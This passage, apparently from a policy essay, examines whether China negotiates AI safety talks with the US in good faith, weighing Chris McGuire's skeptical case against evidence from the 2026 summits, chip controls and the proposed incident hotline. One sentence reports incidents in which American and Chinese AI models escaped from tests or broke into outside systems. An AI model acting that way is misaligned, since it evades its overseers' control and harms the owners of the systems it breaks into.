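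The scholars could still have helped Beijing accept the American proposal. An official considering it could find respected Chinese experts who had already argued, in both Chinese and English, that such a channel was in China's interest. Yuyuan Tantian's article offers a little support for this, since the writer consulted core participants in the Track 2 talks as well as the person connected with the negotiators. But the writer also spoke to a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator, and does not attribute the three aims to anyone in particular.

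### Will Beijing negotiate in good faith?

Some Americans think the details matter little because China would not keep a serious agreement. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, makes the fullest case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a Council on Foreign Relations article published before the May summit. He argues that Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get American technology.

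He thinks China's leaders worry more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. By his estimate, China was about eight months behind and believed it could catch up. A limit on frontier models would make that harder, so he expects Beijing to resist one. He also points to Geneva, where the Americans sent technical experts and, in his account, the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

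McGuire's other evidence comes from arms control. Chinese military strategists have described it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have said that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He says American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, but agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of it. He accepts that the 2024 nuclear promise was sensible but considers it "a class of one", because he cannot think of another military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

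McGuire accepts talks but wants them confined to safety and combined with "maximum pressure", meaning export controls without loopholes. He argues that if the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24, Beijing would fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would comply with an agreement because it feared being caught breaking it.

His account of Geneva is first-hand or close to it, but Geopolitechs offers another interpretation, that China put diplomats in charge because it saw the AI talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. Chinese technical agencies took part in a supporting role. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also describes the two delegations as mismatched, but treats this as a problem of who attends, which governments can fix. Both sides brought grievances to the meeting, with the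 Americans complaining about China's misuse of AI.

The events of 2026 partly test McGuire's view, because Washington did much of what he recommended. It kept its chip controls when it started talks, and later tightened them. According to Roytburg, looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Xi did not get them but still agreed to the incident channel. On 16 November the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi met Trump three days later and again called for cooperation on AI safety.

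This suggests that access to technology is not Beijing's only reason for talking. It does not refute McGuire, because Chinese leaders may still hope to get chips later. They also wanted good relations with Trump for other reasons, including Taiwan and trade. McGuire also predicted that China would avoid agreements that constrain its AI, and so far it has not publicly accepted any such constraints in the talks. The military understanding Bessent described would be the best evidence against the "class of one" argument if Beijing confirmed it.

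The weakest part of McGuire's case is the claim that a wider gap would make China want limits. China might want them, because a country far behind has a lot to gain from restraining the leader. But it might also conclude that limits would keep it behind for good, a fear that a Beijing Daily reporter gave as one reason for rejecting rules on military AI. If Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group is right that China's leaders took the dangers of AI more seriously as Chinese models neared the frontier, pushing China further behind could make them worry less about those dangers and more about America.

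Supporters can also defend talks without trusting Beijing. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch advised low expectations for the September summit but argued that the two governments should build communication channels before the risks become harder to ignore. He pointed to several incidents that summer in which American and Chinese models had escaped from tests or broken into outside systems. A hotline can work between governments that distrust each other, because neither wants to start a conflict over an accident. A ban on certain models requires more trust, because a government might break it in secret to get ahead. McGuire's doubts therefore apply much more strongly to such a ban than to what the two countries have agreed so far.

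### What Washington has not offered

The United States rejects most binding limits on AI, which makes it hard to test whether China would accept one. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Roytburg. At the summit in Shenzhen, where he went to discuss guardrails with Xi, he told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reported. Kyle Chan of Brookings said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times.

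Wang Yi can make China look open and win goodwill abroad by offering to discuss global rules, and China risks little because he knows Washington will probably refuse. A Chinese government that sincerely wanted such rules would make the same offer. The lack of a treaty is therefore weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, since even a sincere government could not have signed one with Trump.

American policy also gives Chinese officials reasons to suspect that safety is a cover for competition. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and stopping the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. After the summit, Bessent said American laboratories had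 to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump said he would be content to sell China only older chips, or none.

Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, concluded in Global Times that Washington wants the two countries to manage AI's risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. This fairly describes what Bessent said and is close to what McGuire recommends. A Chinese official who accepts Cui's analysis could still support a hotline, which helps both countries equally. The same official would be more wary of a cap on the power of frontier models, because it could keep China in second place.

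Whatever Washington's position, Beijing is responsible for some of the gaps in China's record. It could publish its own definition of a reportable incident without waiting for Trump, or promise to report escapes by Chinese models if the United States did the same. It could also confirm in writing that humans must take part in major military decisions. Bessent has already announced that commitment for the United States, so China would not be binding itself alone.
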